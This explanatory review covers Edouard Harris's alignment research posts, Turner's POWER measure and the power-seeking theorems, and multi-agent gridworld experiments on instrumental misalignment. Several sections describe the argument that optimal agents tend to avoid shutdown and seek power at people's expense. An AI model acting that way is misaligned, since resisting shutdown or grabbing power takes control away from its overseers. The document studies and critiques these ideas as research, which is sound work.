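# Edouard Harris's research posts on capability, alignment and power-seeking

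## Edouard Harris and the theory his posts started from

Edouard Harris is a co-founder of Gladstone AI, a company that works on risks from advanced AI. Between 2020 and 2022 he published a small body of technical research on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites for work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The posts give precise, computable definitions of terms that researchers often use informally, such as "capability", "alignment" and "power". Thunderbird School of Global Management's faculty biography, *Edouard Harris*, lists him as an instructor and mentions that he previously co-founded a machine learning training programme backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

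Harris's formal work consists of one post from 2020 and a sequence from October 2022, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, which he wrote with Simon Suo. The dates of Part 1 and of the software come from the LessWrong index page *Power Seeking (AI)*.

- 2020, by early November: *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, on how capable an optimizer is and how well it serves whoever set it going.
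- 12 October 2022: "Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems", Part 1 of the sequence.
- Between 12 and 14 October 2022: "Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems", Part 2, which brings in a simulated human and a simulated AI.
- 14 October 2022: Part 3, in which Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, move the pair to a larger maze and let them block each other's way.
- 24 October 2022: POWERplay, the open-source code behind the experiments.

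Harris's three other posts from these years contain no formal theory. *AI takeoff story* (2021) is a short story set in a universe where making an AI bigger reliably makes it smarter. Another post announced AI Tracker, a website that catalogued very large models and their risks to public safety. The third, from late 2022, is a note on inverse scaling that links to a Google paper on tasks where language models got worse as they grew, then improved at still larger sizes.

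### Gradient descent and mesa-optimizers

The 2020 post is about gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks. The designer chooses a loss function, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a language model the loss is high when the network gave little probability to the word that actually came next. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, of which a large model has billions, and the gradient is the list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each parameter went up slightly. Every training step moves each parameter a little way against its slope:

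new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

If a network has a single parameter θ and the loss (θ − 3)², the slope at θ = 0 is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter to 0.6. The next step moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3, where the slope is zero and the movement stops. Harris built the 2020 post on the fact that a more complicated loss function also has flat places above its lowest point, where the movement stops too.

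The post takes its vocabulary from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which uses "optimizer" only for a system that internally searches through possibilities for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything, while the person who designed it is. Gradient descent is also an optimizer, since it searches through parameter settings, and the network it finds might run a search of its own, for instance by comparing plans. In that case gradient descent is the base optimizer and the network is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as opposed to "meta", "above"). The base objective is the loss or reward that training improves, and the mesa-objective is what the network's own search aims at.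 Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective; training keeps one that happens to score well on the base objective.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy case to show how a mesa-objective can differ from the base objective. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate competently to the red objects. They call the task of closing this gap between base objective and mesa-objective the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. They also draw a looser analogy to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced humans with aims of their own, who sometimes decide not to have children.

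Harris kept these terms but applied them one level up. In the 2020 post, the human designer is the base optimizer, and gradient descent, which was the base optimizer in the 2019 paper, is the mesa-optimizer.

### States, rewards and instrumental convergence

The 2022 posts use reinforcement learning, where an agent collects rewards as it acts. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state and arrives in the next state. In a gridworld, a toy environment made of cells, the state is the agent's position, and the actions are moving to a neighbouring cell or staying put. A reward function R gives each state a number, and Harris considers only rewards that don't depend on the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

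The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. With γ = 0.1, a reward three steps off counts for a thousandth. With γ = 0.99 it keeps 97 per cent. An optimal policy earns the largest possible discounted total from every starting state, and V*(s, γ) stands for that total starting from state s. When moves have certain outcomes, V* follows a simple rule:

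V*(s, γ) = R(s) + γ × (the highest V* among the states one step away)

Value iteration, the method Harris used, starts from a guess and applies this rule to every state again and again until the numbers settle.

Harris treats the reward function as the agent's terminal goal, what it wants for its own sake. Alignment researchers have argued over whether reward should be interpreted this way, but doing so causes no problems here. As Harris points out in a footnote, these agents follow exactly optimal policies, so the sampled reward function accounts for practically everything they do. That isn't guaranteed for a neural network trained with reinforcement learning.

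Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means. For example, money helps both a would-be janitor and a would-be president, and almost any agent will achieve little once it is switched off. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have used this reasoning to argue that highly intelligent machines would seek power. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador replied that people who worry about this are projecting human drives onto machines. The informal thesis is hard to test because so much depends on what "tend to" means and which goals one has in mind. Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, set out to state it mathematically.

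### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which reached the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a reinforcement learning problem V* already measures how well an agent can do at one goal. Average it over many goals, make two corrections, and the result is POWER, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

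POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The E is an average over reward functions, drawn from a distribution that the researcher has to choose. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's starting state, which the agent did not choose. The factor in front divides the total by the sum of the discount weights on all future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), to give a weighted average of future reward per step. Without this division, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

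For a very short-sighted agent one can work the number out by hand. Put the rule for V* into the formula and, where moves have certain outcomes, it reduces to

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) · E[the highest V* one step away]

As γ approaches zero, V* of a neighbouring state approaches that state's own reward, and POWER approaches the expected value of the best reward within one step.

Now let every cell's reward be an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1, as in Harris's experiments. Suppose the agent can choose among n next states. The best of n draws falls below x only if all n do, which happens with probability xⁿ, and the average of the best draw is therefore the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1. That comes to n/(n + 1). On a 3x3 grid where the agent may stay put, a corner cell offers three next states (two neighbours and itself), an edge cell four and the centre five:

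| Position | Next states | POWER as γ nears 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Edge | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Centre | 5 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

The centre has the highest POWER, as intuition suggests, though by less than one might expect. At the other extreme, an agent that hardly discounts future rewards can walk to the best of the nine cells and stay there. The few steps on the way barely count, so its POWER approaches 9/10 from every cell. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result: if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards run from 0 to 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ = 0.99. A heat map of POWER for a far-sighted agent can therefore show a bright centre even when the differences are very small, because the colours are rescaled to fit.

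POWER values also depend on the details of the environment. On grids where the agent can stay in any cell, POWER rises as the agent's planning horizon lengthens. Harris remarks that this always happens, but one of Turner's examples is an exception. In it, the agent can stay in a state or move to a neighboring one, from which it must return immediately. The first state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 0.67 for a short-sighted agent to 0.58 for a far-sighted one, because when the neighboring state has the better reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

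The choice of distribution matters even more. With uniform rewards, a dead state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the distribution contained only one reward function, which gave reward only in the dead state, that state would have the highest POWER.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

If a suitable distribution can make any state look powerful, the claim that "most goals favour power" needs a clear meaning. Turner and colleagues define it by counting reward functions. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions produced by shuffling which states get which rewards. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if, for every starting reward function, it is best under at least as many members of the orbit as the other action is.

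A small example shows how the count works. An agent that tries to maximize its long-run average reward must turn left or right. If it turns left, it reaches state a and stays there for ever. If it turns right, it can choose state b or c, and it stays in that state for ever. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Turning left is best only in the two where a gets the 3, so turning right is best in the other four.

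The general proof does not need the full count. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping the rewards of a and b gives a function that makes right strictly better. Each function that favors left therefore pairs with a different one that favors right, so at least as many functions favor right as favor left. Because right also offers c, there are other reward functions that make right strictly better.

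The argument requires a symmetry in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabeled. When γ is below 1, this condition is strict because the copy must reproduce every route and its timing, and Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy. When the agent maximizes average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1, the copy only has to match the long-run patterns the agent could settle into. Many more environments meet this condition, especially regular ones like a row of similar rooms, although irregular randomness can still break the symmetry.

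The paper became well known among alignment researchers for its application to shutdown. Being switched off can be treated as a terminal state, which the agent can enter but never leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of a thousand other states, and the rewards are all different, shutdown is the best place to end up in only one of every 1,001 shuffles of the rewards. The same is true of any other single state, such as being at one particular spot on the floor of a room, but an agent can cross that spot on its way elsewhere. It cannot pass through shutdown, so most of the shuffled reward functions make it optimal to avoid entering that state. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a Pac-Man game in which a ghost is to the left. Most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, favour going right, because the "game over" screen is a single state and staying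 alive keeps thousands of long-run patterns available.

The mathematics is sound, but I think the voting is the weak point for practical purposes. Counting one vote per shuffle doesn't describe how people choose reward functions, since designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that reward functions free of bad power-seeking may still be hard to specify. Their proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the approach to many decision-makers that are not optimal. Some of the later criticism of the theorems came from Turner himself.

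The same paper introduced the POWER measure and the theorems, but they concern different quantities. POWER averages how much reward agents can get from a state. The theorems concern the number of reward functions under which an action is better, regardless of the margin. Suppose that state x is worth 0.52 under each of ten reward functions, while y is worth 0.50 under nine of them and 1.00 under the tenth. Then y has the higher average, 0.55, but x is worth more under nine of the ten. Turner and colleagues also give an example of an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Harris's 2022 posts use the measure and prove nothing new about the number of reward functions that make an action better. A map of POWER on a grid shows where an agent would be well placed if its goal were still unknown, not where agents with actual goals will go.

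### POWER with more than one agent

All of this concerns a single agent, but the fear behind the thesis is that machines will gain power and people will lose it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources in ways that harm others, and they say that nobody yet formally understood when this happens.

Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, began tackling the problem using Bayesian games. In these games, each player privately receives a "type", here representing a goal, and then all the players act once without seeing one another's choices. Stavrianos fixes everyone's strategy and defines a player's POWER as the best expected reward that player could get by changing only their own action, averaged over their possible goals. In constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWER sums to at least that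 total. The two are equal if and only if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

The game of matching pennies illustrates the result. Two players each show a coin. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match, and loses a point to the second if they differ. Suppose both always show heads. The first player wins every time, and has a POWER of 1. The second could win every time by switching to tails, and so also has a POWER of 1. Their POWER adds up to 2, even though their rewards always add up to 0. If both instead show heads or tails at random with equal odds, neither can gain by changing strategy, and both have a POWER of 0. Better play removes the chances to gain that each player's mistakes had given the other. Stavrianos uses the term power-scarcity for the broader idea that in games with several agents, one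 player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's.

The theorem assumes conflict rather than explaining it, since players in a constant-sum game are opposed by definition. The game also lasts for a single move, so players can't occupy positions or block each other's routes. Stavrianos proposed addressing both limitations in future work by extending POWER to games played over many steps and relating it to how strongly the players' reward functions correlate.

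The obstacle to the first of these is V*. The best achievable value from a state is a definite number when there is one agent, but with two agents, the best that either can do depends on the other's policy. One could require each policy to be optimal against the other, which is again a Nash equilibrium, but a game may have several. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if both go to the north end of a corridor, 0.5 each if both go to the south end, and nothing if they go to different ends. Both going north and both going south are equilibria, because neither agent gains by switching alone. The starting position is worth 1 to each agent in the north equilibrium and 0.5 in the south, and the definition of POWER doesn't specify which value to average. In October 2022, Harris avoided this problem by having the agents learn in turn. The simulated human learns first and then stops, and the simulated AI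 learns against that frozen policy.

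## 2020: defining capability and alignment for gradient descent

*Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* starts from Evan Hubinger's observation to Harris that alignment researchers were using "inner alignment" in two ways. In the 2019 paper, it meant closing the gap between base objective and mesa-objective. Many people had since used it more loosely, saying that inner alignment fails when a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its objective doesn't. Harris credits Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, with the intuition behind this looser meaning, which is that outer and inner alignment together should rule out accidents. On this view, if the base objective is something people want, inner alignment has to cover whatever else could stop the system from trying to achieve it.

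The two meanings differ for a network that runs no search of its own. Such a network has no mesa-objective, so it can't have an inner alignment problem under the 2019 definition, but it could still head for red objects instead of doors. Harris treated the network only as the product of gradient descent and used the looser meaning, which let him study inner alignment without first deciding whether neural networks are optimizers.

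In a November 2020 comment on Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Harris defended his choice to count the human designer as the base optimizer. He argued that people belong in the hierarchy of optimizers and that the same terms should apply to them. In his example, a researcher builds an agent and the agent builds a sub-agent, so there are three levels of optimizer, and the sub-agent is the researcher's "mesa-mesa-optimizer".

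### What gradient descent minimizes, according to Harris

The post's example is a simplified language model, a network that gives each possible next word a probability. Its loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, averaged over the training set. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. For simplicity, every training step uses the entire dataset, which removes the randomness of ordinary training on small samples.

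Suppose the designer cares only about L. To find out whether gradient descent really minimizes it, Harris looked at where the process stops, which is wherever every slope is zero. That is true at the lowest point of the loss (the global minimum), but also at local minima, which are the bottoms of shallower valleys, at local maxima, and at saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. The designer would much rather end up at some of these points than at others. Gradient descent, Harris argued, treats them all as equally good. What they share is that the summed size of the slopes is zero:

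G(t) = |∂L/∂θ₁| + |∂L/∂θ₂| + … + |∂L/∂θ_M|

M is the number of parameters, and the slopes are those at training step t. Harris called G the "true objective" of gradient descent and said that whenever G is above zero, the process pushes it back towards zero with a force proportional to G.

Harris illustrated the idea by comparing two optimizers, A and B, that differ only in their starting parameters. A happens to start in a valley that leads to the global minimum, while B starts in one that leads to a local minimum. Both bring G to zero, but A ends with a lower loss. Harris concluded that they are equally capable at minimizing G, but that A is better aligned with the designer's objective.

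Optimizer C starts at the same point as A, but its learning rate stays constant while A's decays towards zero. C therefore circles the minimum chaotically and never settles, so on average both G and L stay higher for C than for A. Harris attributed this to C's lower capability, since making C better at minimizing G would also lower L.

A constant learning rate doesn't always have this effect. In the earlier example, the loss (θ − 3)², θ converges to 3 with a constant rate of 0.1. With a rate of 1, it alternates between 0 and 6 forever. Cohen (2026) writes in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* that gradient descent oscillates on quadratic losses like this one if the curvature is too high. Random batches would also keep C moving, but Harris had excluded those. Decay can also stop θ short of the minimum. If the rate starts at 0.1 and halves at every step, θ stalls near 1.05, where the slope is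 still about −3.9.

### The definitions

Harris defined the capability of an optimizer, with respect to an objective, as the average change in that objective since the start of an endless run:

C = lim (T→∞) (1/T) · Σ [L(t) − L(0)], summing from t = 1 to T

When a training run converges, capability equals the final value of the loss L minus its starting value. If the loss falls from 5 to 2, capability is −3. A more negative number is better because lower loss is better.

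The alignment factor compares what happened to the designer's objective with what happened to the delegate's:

alignment factor = lim (T→∞) Σ [L(t) − L(0)] / Σ [G(t) − G(0)]

If L falls by 3 in the long run while G falls by 6, the alignment factor is 0.5. Harris describes it as the extent to which progress on the mesa-objective drags the base objective along. When both capabilities are finite (and G's isn't zero), rearranging gives

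designer's capability on L = alignment factor × gradient descent's capability on G

Harris interprets this as a general rule about delegation. If you give a subordinate a goal, your success depends on how good they are at achieving their own goals, multiplied by how well those goals match yours. That sounds right as a description of delegation, but the equation isn't evidence for it, because it only restates the definition of the alignment factor. The equation would also hold for the loss and the temperature of the room, as long as the temperature changed.

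Under these definitions, according to Harris, adding neurons to a network improves the alignment of gradient descent, not its capability as people usually think. Gradient descent may bring G to zero just as well on a small network as on a large one, so its capability doesn't systematically increase. Its alignment improves because minimizing G brings the loss lower on the larger network.

This conclusion fits the comparison of A and B better than it fits the formula. If a run ends with G at zero, its capability with respect to G is −G(0), which depends only on how steep the loss was at the start. A and B start in different places, so the formula will usually give them different capabilities, although Harris called them equally capable. Adding neurons adds terms to G, which can also change G(0).

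Harris knew that the two quantities were fragile, since an optimizer in his sense includes its dataset and its starting parameters, and a slight change to either could change the results a lot. He therefore added definitions for what happens under a perturbation, meaning any finite change to the optimizer:

- Capability is robust if it stays approximately the same after the perturbation. Alignment is robust if the alignment factor does, when either or both optimizers change.
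- Capability generalizes to a new objective if it stays approximately the same when only the objective changes. Alignment generalizes if the alignment factor survives a change to the base optimizer's objective.

Inner alignment then means that the alignment factor stays high across the datasets people expect the optimizers to encounter. Harris doesn't specify in the post how close "approximately" is or what counts as high. He hoped to find out whether alignment improves as networks grow and whether it declines sharply beyond some size.

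All of these definitions describe what happens in the limit of an infinitely long run, and Harris admitted that they could therefore allow almost any behavior along the way. In his extreme example, a system devoted to human happiness removes people's brains, learns that they didn't want this, and then grows them new bodies. He called alignment in the limit "weak" and proposed a "strong" version for the next N steps, which might guarantee that the loss never exceeds some level during those steps. He wasn't sure which version would be easier to prove, and he left open the possibility that some good outcomes can be reached only by going through a bad period.

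### A test with one parameter

Harris gave no numerical example, but a loss with a single parameter is enough to test the claim about G. The following example is not from his post:

L(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2

The slope is x³ − x, which is zero at three points. At x = 1 and x = −1 the loss has its lowest value, −0.25. At x = 0 it has a local maximum. With one parameter, G is just the size of the slope, |x³ − x|. Starting at x = 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves right and settles at x = 1:

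| x | Loss L | Slope size G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.099 |
| 0.3 | −0.043 | 0.273 |
| 0.577 | −0.139 | 0.385 |
| 0.8 | −0.218 | 0.288 |
| 1 | −0.250 | 0 |

The loss falls throughout, while G almost quadruples over the first 20 steps before it starts to fall. That rise wouldn't be decisive by itself, since Harris was concerned with the long run and G does end at zero. The direction of movement is stronger evidence. The nearest point with zero slope is the top of the hill at x = 0, only 0.1 to the left. A procedure that followed the slope of G downhill would go there, but gradient descent moves right. Harris was right that the step size depends on the gradient, but the direction of the step comes from L. With small steps, G falls only where the loss curves upwards along the path, which in this example means beyond x = 0.577.

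Theory supports the same conclusion in general. UBC's *Optimization* lecture notes prove that with a small enough learning rate, every step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. They add that gradient descent can end at a local maximum only if it starts exactly there. *Saddles Again* (2016) explains that if the loss curves downwards in some direction at a saddle point, the starting points that lead to it have "measure zero", so a randomly chosen start has no chance of leading there. Gradient descent is therefore more likely to end at some points with zero gradient than at others.

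Gradient descent can still get stuck in a poor local minimum, as optimizer B does. But if gradient descent is minimizing L by small local steps, then B's problem is that it minimizes L badly from its starting point. That looks like a failure of capability, but Harris used B as his main illustration of a failure of alignment.

The alignment factor has problems of its own. For any run that ends at x = 1, it works out as |1 − x²|/(4x), where x is the starting point:

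| Start | Change in L | Change in G | Alignment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.250 | −0.010 | 25 |
| 0.1 | −0.245 | −0.099 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.009 | −0.171 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −2.250 | −6.000 | 0.375 |

All four runs reach the same minimum, the best one available, so the designer has no reason to prefer one result to another. Yet the largest alignment factor is about 500 times the smallest. The factor grows without limit as the starting point approaches the top of the hill and shrinks to zero as it approaches the minimum. By Harris's definition, then, alignment here isn't robust to a change of starting point.

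### The comments and the missing correction

Shah summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, and put a draft in the comments. The draft presents G as the mesa-objective, provided that the learning rate decays on an appropriate schedule. Shah also noted that people may want guarantees about an optimizer's behaviour before it reaches the limit.

A reader whom Harris addressed as Adam liked that Harris treated the human as the base optimizer, because this removes the question of whether and why a base optimizer would produce a mesa-optimizer. Adam first wondered why capability averages over the whole run rather than dividing the final change by the number of steps, T. Adam's explanation, which Harris agreed with, was that the simpler quantity goes to zero as T grows for every optimizer that settles down. For example, if the loss falls by 3 and stays there,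 the quantity is −3/T.

Another commenter doubted Harris's interpretation of the "real objective" and suggested looking for stable equilibria and calling them that. In the one-parameter example, x = 1 and x = −1 are stable because gradient descent returns to them after a small push. Any push from x = 0 sends it away, but G doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of point. In his reply, Harris discussed a separate difficulty, that the true objective isn't unique. Multiplying G by a positive number gives an equally valid version of it, and doubling G halves the alignment factor. He conceded that this could make the definitions less useful and said he would soon run experiments on a couple of real systems.

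The same commenter asked whether annealing already gives weak alignment with any objective. Annealing makes random jumps, which are larger where the loss is high, and gradually reduces them. The commenter suggested that people leave it out of gradient descent because they expect it to do worse in the short term, which concerns strong alignment. Harris answered that annealing changes the mesa-objective, so its effect on alignment depends on how well the optimizer does at the new objective and how that affects the base objective.

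In his reply to Shah, Harris went further and wrote that the form he had claimed for the mesa-objective "is in fact wrong", as "Charlie" had correctly hinted in another comment. Charlie was almost certainly the person who raised stable equilibria, since Shah and Adam started the other two comment threads. Harris said he was working on a correction, but it doesn't seem to have appeared, and the post still contains the original formula for G. The post calls itself the first in a series, but Harris published no sequel.

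In May 2021, in a comment on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a plan for treating inner alignment mathematically, Harris said that he now disagreed with around 20 per cent of his 2020 post but still considered it "a decent first stab". He didn't say which parts he disagreed with. If they included G, more than a fifth of the post would be affected, because the comparisons of A, B and C and the claim about neurons all depend on G. The general formulas for capability and the alignment factor could be kept with some other mesa-objective in place of G, though they would still depend on the starting point.

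In other comments, Harris tried defining a mesa-objective by behaviour. If an experimenter put an agent in every possible environment and recorded its actions, any objective consistent with all of those actions would count as its mesa-objective. He based this on a proof that an experimenter who can vary the environment at will can recover an agent's reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions and an agent that acts optimally. Harris acknowledged that nobody could run the full experiment in practice.

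### Capability and alignment as costs

Harris later drew the distinction between capability and alignment differently, in a discussion with the alignment researcher Alex Flint under Flint's essay *Alignment versus AI Alignment*. The essay compares aligning AI with aligning companies, governments and other systems. Flint had listed several ways to align a company, including repeating a clear mission statement, promoting people who take well-judged risks, and iterating quickly in the early days. Harris asked whether these were really capability techniques, since they would help a company with almost any mission. Flint replied that good incentives let a founder trust the net effect of everyone's work without watching all of it, and that the clarity that alignment requires tends to increase capability too.

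Harris accepted that a specific mission statement is an alignment technique, but he did not accept that quick iteration is one, because a founder could build a company that iterates quickly but doesn't pursue the intended mission. As a rule of thumb, he proposed that a capability lowers the cost to a system of accomplishing any goal, averaged over its possible goals with a reasonable prior (a weighting of how likely each goal is). Alignment raises the relative cost of the kinds of goals the operator doesn't want. He saw a spectrum between the two, since even a mission statement helps with every goal that is a plausible reading of it.

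Suppose a company could pursue three equally likely goals, each of which would take 12 months, and its founder wants only one of them. Faster iteration that cuts all three to 6 months improves only capability. A rule that leaves the wanted goal at 12 months and raises the other two to 24 improves alignment, but it raises the average from 12 months to 20, so by the same rule of thumb it reduces capability. Cutting only the wanted goal to 6 months improves both, because the average falls to 10 months and the other goals now take twice as long as the wanted one.

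Flint restated the idea in terms of outcomes. Capability makes it more likely that the company succeeds at some goal, and alignment makes it more likely that it succeeds at the operator's goal. Harris broadly agreed, but pointed out that this requires a rule for matching outcomes to goals, and that a real system can't perceive every difference between outcomes. As its perception improves, it can have more finely distinguished goals, so the set of goals one averages over changes.

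The capability half of Harris's rule resembles POWER, which also averages over possible goals. But POWER scores the situation of an agent that already acts optimally, while Harris's capability also depends on how good the system is at getting things done. The 2020 formula measures progress on one objective in one run, without averaging over goals, so it can't show whether an optimizer would do well on another objective.

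## October 2022: measuring instrumental value for a human and an AI

In Part 1 of *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo mapped the POWER of a single agent in a maze on a 7x7 grid. With a discount factor of 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it hardly mattered where in the maze a junction was. The n/(n + 1) rule, where n is the number of possible next states, predicts this pattern. A dead end has two next states (the agent can go back or stay put), a corridor has three and a three-way junction has four, so the rule gives POWER values of 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80.

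With a discount factor of 0.99, only a few cells near the centre had high POWER. Harris and Suo compared two junctions with the same number of exits. An agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the far corner of the maze from the outlying junction, but it can reach any cell within 7 steps from the central one. They took the small number of high-POWER cells as a hint that several far-sighted agents might compete for them, but drew no firm conclusion from experiments with one agent.

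### Training the human first and the AI second

The sequence asks whether AIs that learn faster than people will compete with them by default. To study this, Harris and Suo put two agents on one grid, Agent H for the human and Agent A for the AI. Both move at the same moment. A state is now a joint state, the positions of both agents taken together, and each agent has its own reward function, which gives a number to every joint state. The procedure has four steps:

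1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent.
2. Train H to act optimally while A moves at random, with every available move equally likely.
3. Freeze H's policy and train A to act optimally against it.
4. Let the two trained policies run together, and work out the discounted reward that each agent can expect from every joint state.

Averaging over many pairs of reward functions then gives each agent's POWER:

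POWER of H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

POWER of A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_A(s, γ) − R_A(s)]

V_H and V_A are the discounted totals from step 4, and R_H and R_A are the two reward functions. These formulas come from the technical appendix to Part 2. In the main text, the equation for H mistakenly subtracts the AI's reward, R_A(s), and Harris and Suo repeat the error in Part 3. The error doesn't affect the results, because both agents' rewards average 1/2 in every state.

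The order of training represents a difference in speed. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded Gladstone AI with Edouard Harris, gives an example in *New Research*, his notes to a podcast interview with Edouard. People now control the fate of trees that took root before the Industrial Revolution. Evolution is so slow that nature looks static to a human learner, and human learning might look just as static to an AI running at electronic speed.

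A's POWER measures the best A can do given what H does, which is close to how Stavrianos defined a player's POWER. H's POWER instead measures what H gets from a policy it learned in a world without a trained AI. H might do better if it could relearn its policy, but the definition doesn't allow that. A low value for H can therefore mean that its position offers little, that its policy is out of date, or both.

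### Results on a 3x3 grid

Each agent can stand in any of the nine cells of a 3x3 grid, and the two can share a cell, so there are 81 joint states. They can also pass through each other.

Harris and Suo first gave both agents the same reward function in every draw. The POWER correlation across the 81 joint states was exactly 1. They pointed out that this was inevitable, because two agents that always receive the same reward at the same moment must get the same value from every joint state. H's POWER was 0.9139 with H in the centre and A in a corner, and 0.9206 with H in a corner and A in the centre, so H gained more from A's freedom of movement than from its own. This makes sense because A chooses its moves to suit H's policy, while H planned for a partner that moved at random.

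Harris and Suo then drew the two reward functions independently. H's POWER was now highest with H in the centre and A in a corner, lower with both in the centre, and lower still with H in a corner. A's POWER was highest when A was in the centre, and H's position barely affected it. The correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. They called this result instrumental misalignment-by-default, meaning that joint states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other even though their reward functions are independent.

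The experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that two such agents will, on average, compete. H learned its policy without a trained AI present, so it never tries to keep A out of the centre. A gains almost nothing from pushing H into a corner, since A's POWER is nearly the same wherever H stands. The negative correlation comes from a one-sided effect, in which A's freedom is good for A and bad for H.

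Harris and Suo also asked how similar the goals must be for the effect to disappear. They mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical reward functions with some probability and independent ones otherwise. That probability equals the reward correlation, and the POWER correlation reached zero when the reward correlation was about 0.2. Turner pointed out to them that each joint state's POWER under the mixture is a weighted average of its POWER in the two pure cases.

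Because the mixing applies to whole reward functions, a reward correlation of 0.2 means a one-in-five chance that the AI shares the human's goals completely. An AI that always shared them slightly could have a different threshold, and Harris and Suo warned that the result depends strongly on the mixing scheme. Jeremie Harris wrote that preventing competition may require "extreme precision" in designing AI systems. A threshold of 0.2 supports this poorly, because at that correlation the AI's goal is still unrelated to the human's in most draws.

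Harris and Suo also warned about using correlation to measure alignment. They considered it good enough for their toy cases but useless for real applications. Suppose H values 100 states at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and A's values are identical except that H's worst state is worth 1 to A. The reward correlation is 0.94, but a far-sighted A that can reach any state will head for the state H likes least.

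### Why independent goals gave a negative correlation

In Part 2, Harris and Suo called it remarkable that misalignment appeared even though the agents could not touch each other. A calculation for very short-sighted agents, which is not in their posts, shows where the misalignment comes from. As the discount factor approaches zero, only the reward on the next step matters.

H's policy is fixed, so A's training accounts for exactly where H will go next. If A has n moves, it can choose among n joint states with independent rewards, and its POWER is n/(n + 1) regardless of H's position.

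H has a harder problem because each of its moves could lead to several joint states, depending on what A does. Suppose H has four moves and A has three, so each of H's moves could lead to any of three joint states. H trained against a random A, so it averages the three rewards for each of its moves and picks the move with the highest average. A then moves to suit its own rewards, which are unrelated to H's, so the three outcomes are still equally likely from H's point of view. H's POWER is therefore the expected value of the highest average.

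An average of several random rewards tends to be closer to 1/2 than a single reward is. The more moves A has, the more rewards go into each average, and the less H can gain by choosing well. If A could only stand still, H would get 0.8 from its four moves. If A has three moves, H gets about 0.67, and if A has four, H gets about 0.65. Harris and Suo reported that in the maze, at a discount factor of 0.1, H's POWER fell from 0.680 when A stood in a corridor, where it has three moves, to 0.653 when A stood at a junction, where it has four. Both numbers are close to the calculated ones if H has four moves.

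The same method gives H's POWER on the whole 3x3 grid:

| H's position | A in a corner (3 moves) | A at an edge (4 moves) | A in the centre (5 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Edge | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Centre | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

A has the same POWER as a single agent on the same grid, ranging from 0.75 in a corner to 0.83 in the centre. Over the 81 joint states, this gives a POWER correlation of about −0.6, slightly stronger than the −0.5 that Harris and Suo found. However, the effect on H is small: H loses at most about 0.04 when A moves from a corner to the centre. The correlation doesn't reflect this because it measures how consistently two quantities change together, not how much they change.

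In this limit, A's training doesn't affect H's POWER, which would be exactly the same if A kept moving at random, because A's choices are unrelated to H's rewards either way. H does worse when A has more moves because H then has less control over which joint state comes next. Harris and Suo describe H's situation as "an AI-dominated world", which suggests a different picture. For agents that look further ahead, A's training can affect H, as in one example from the maze.

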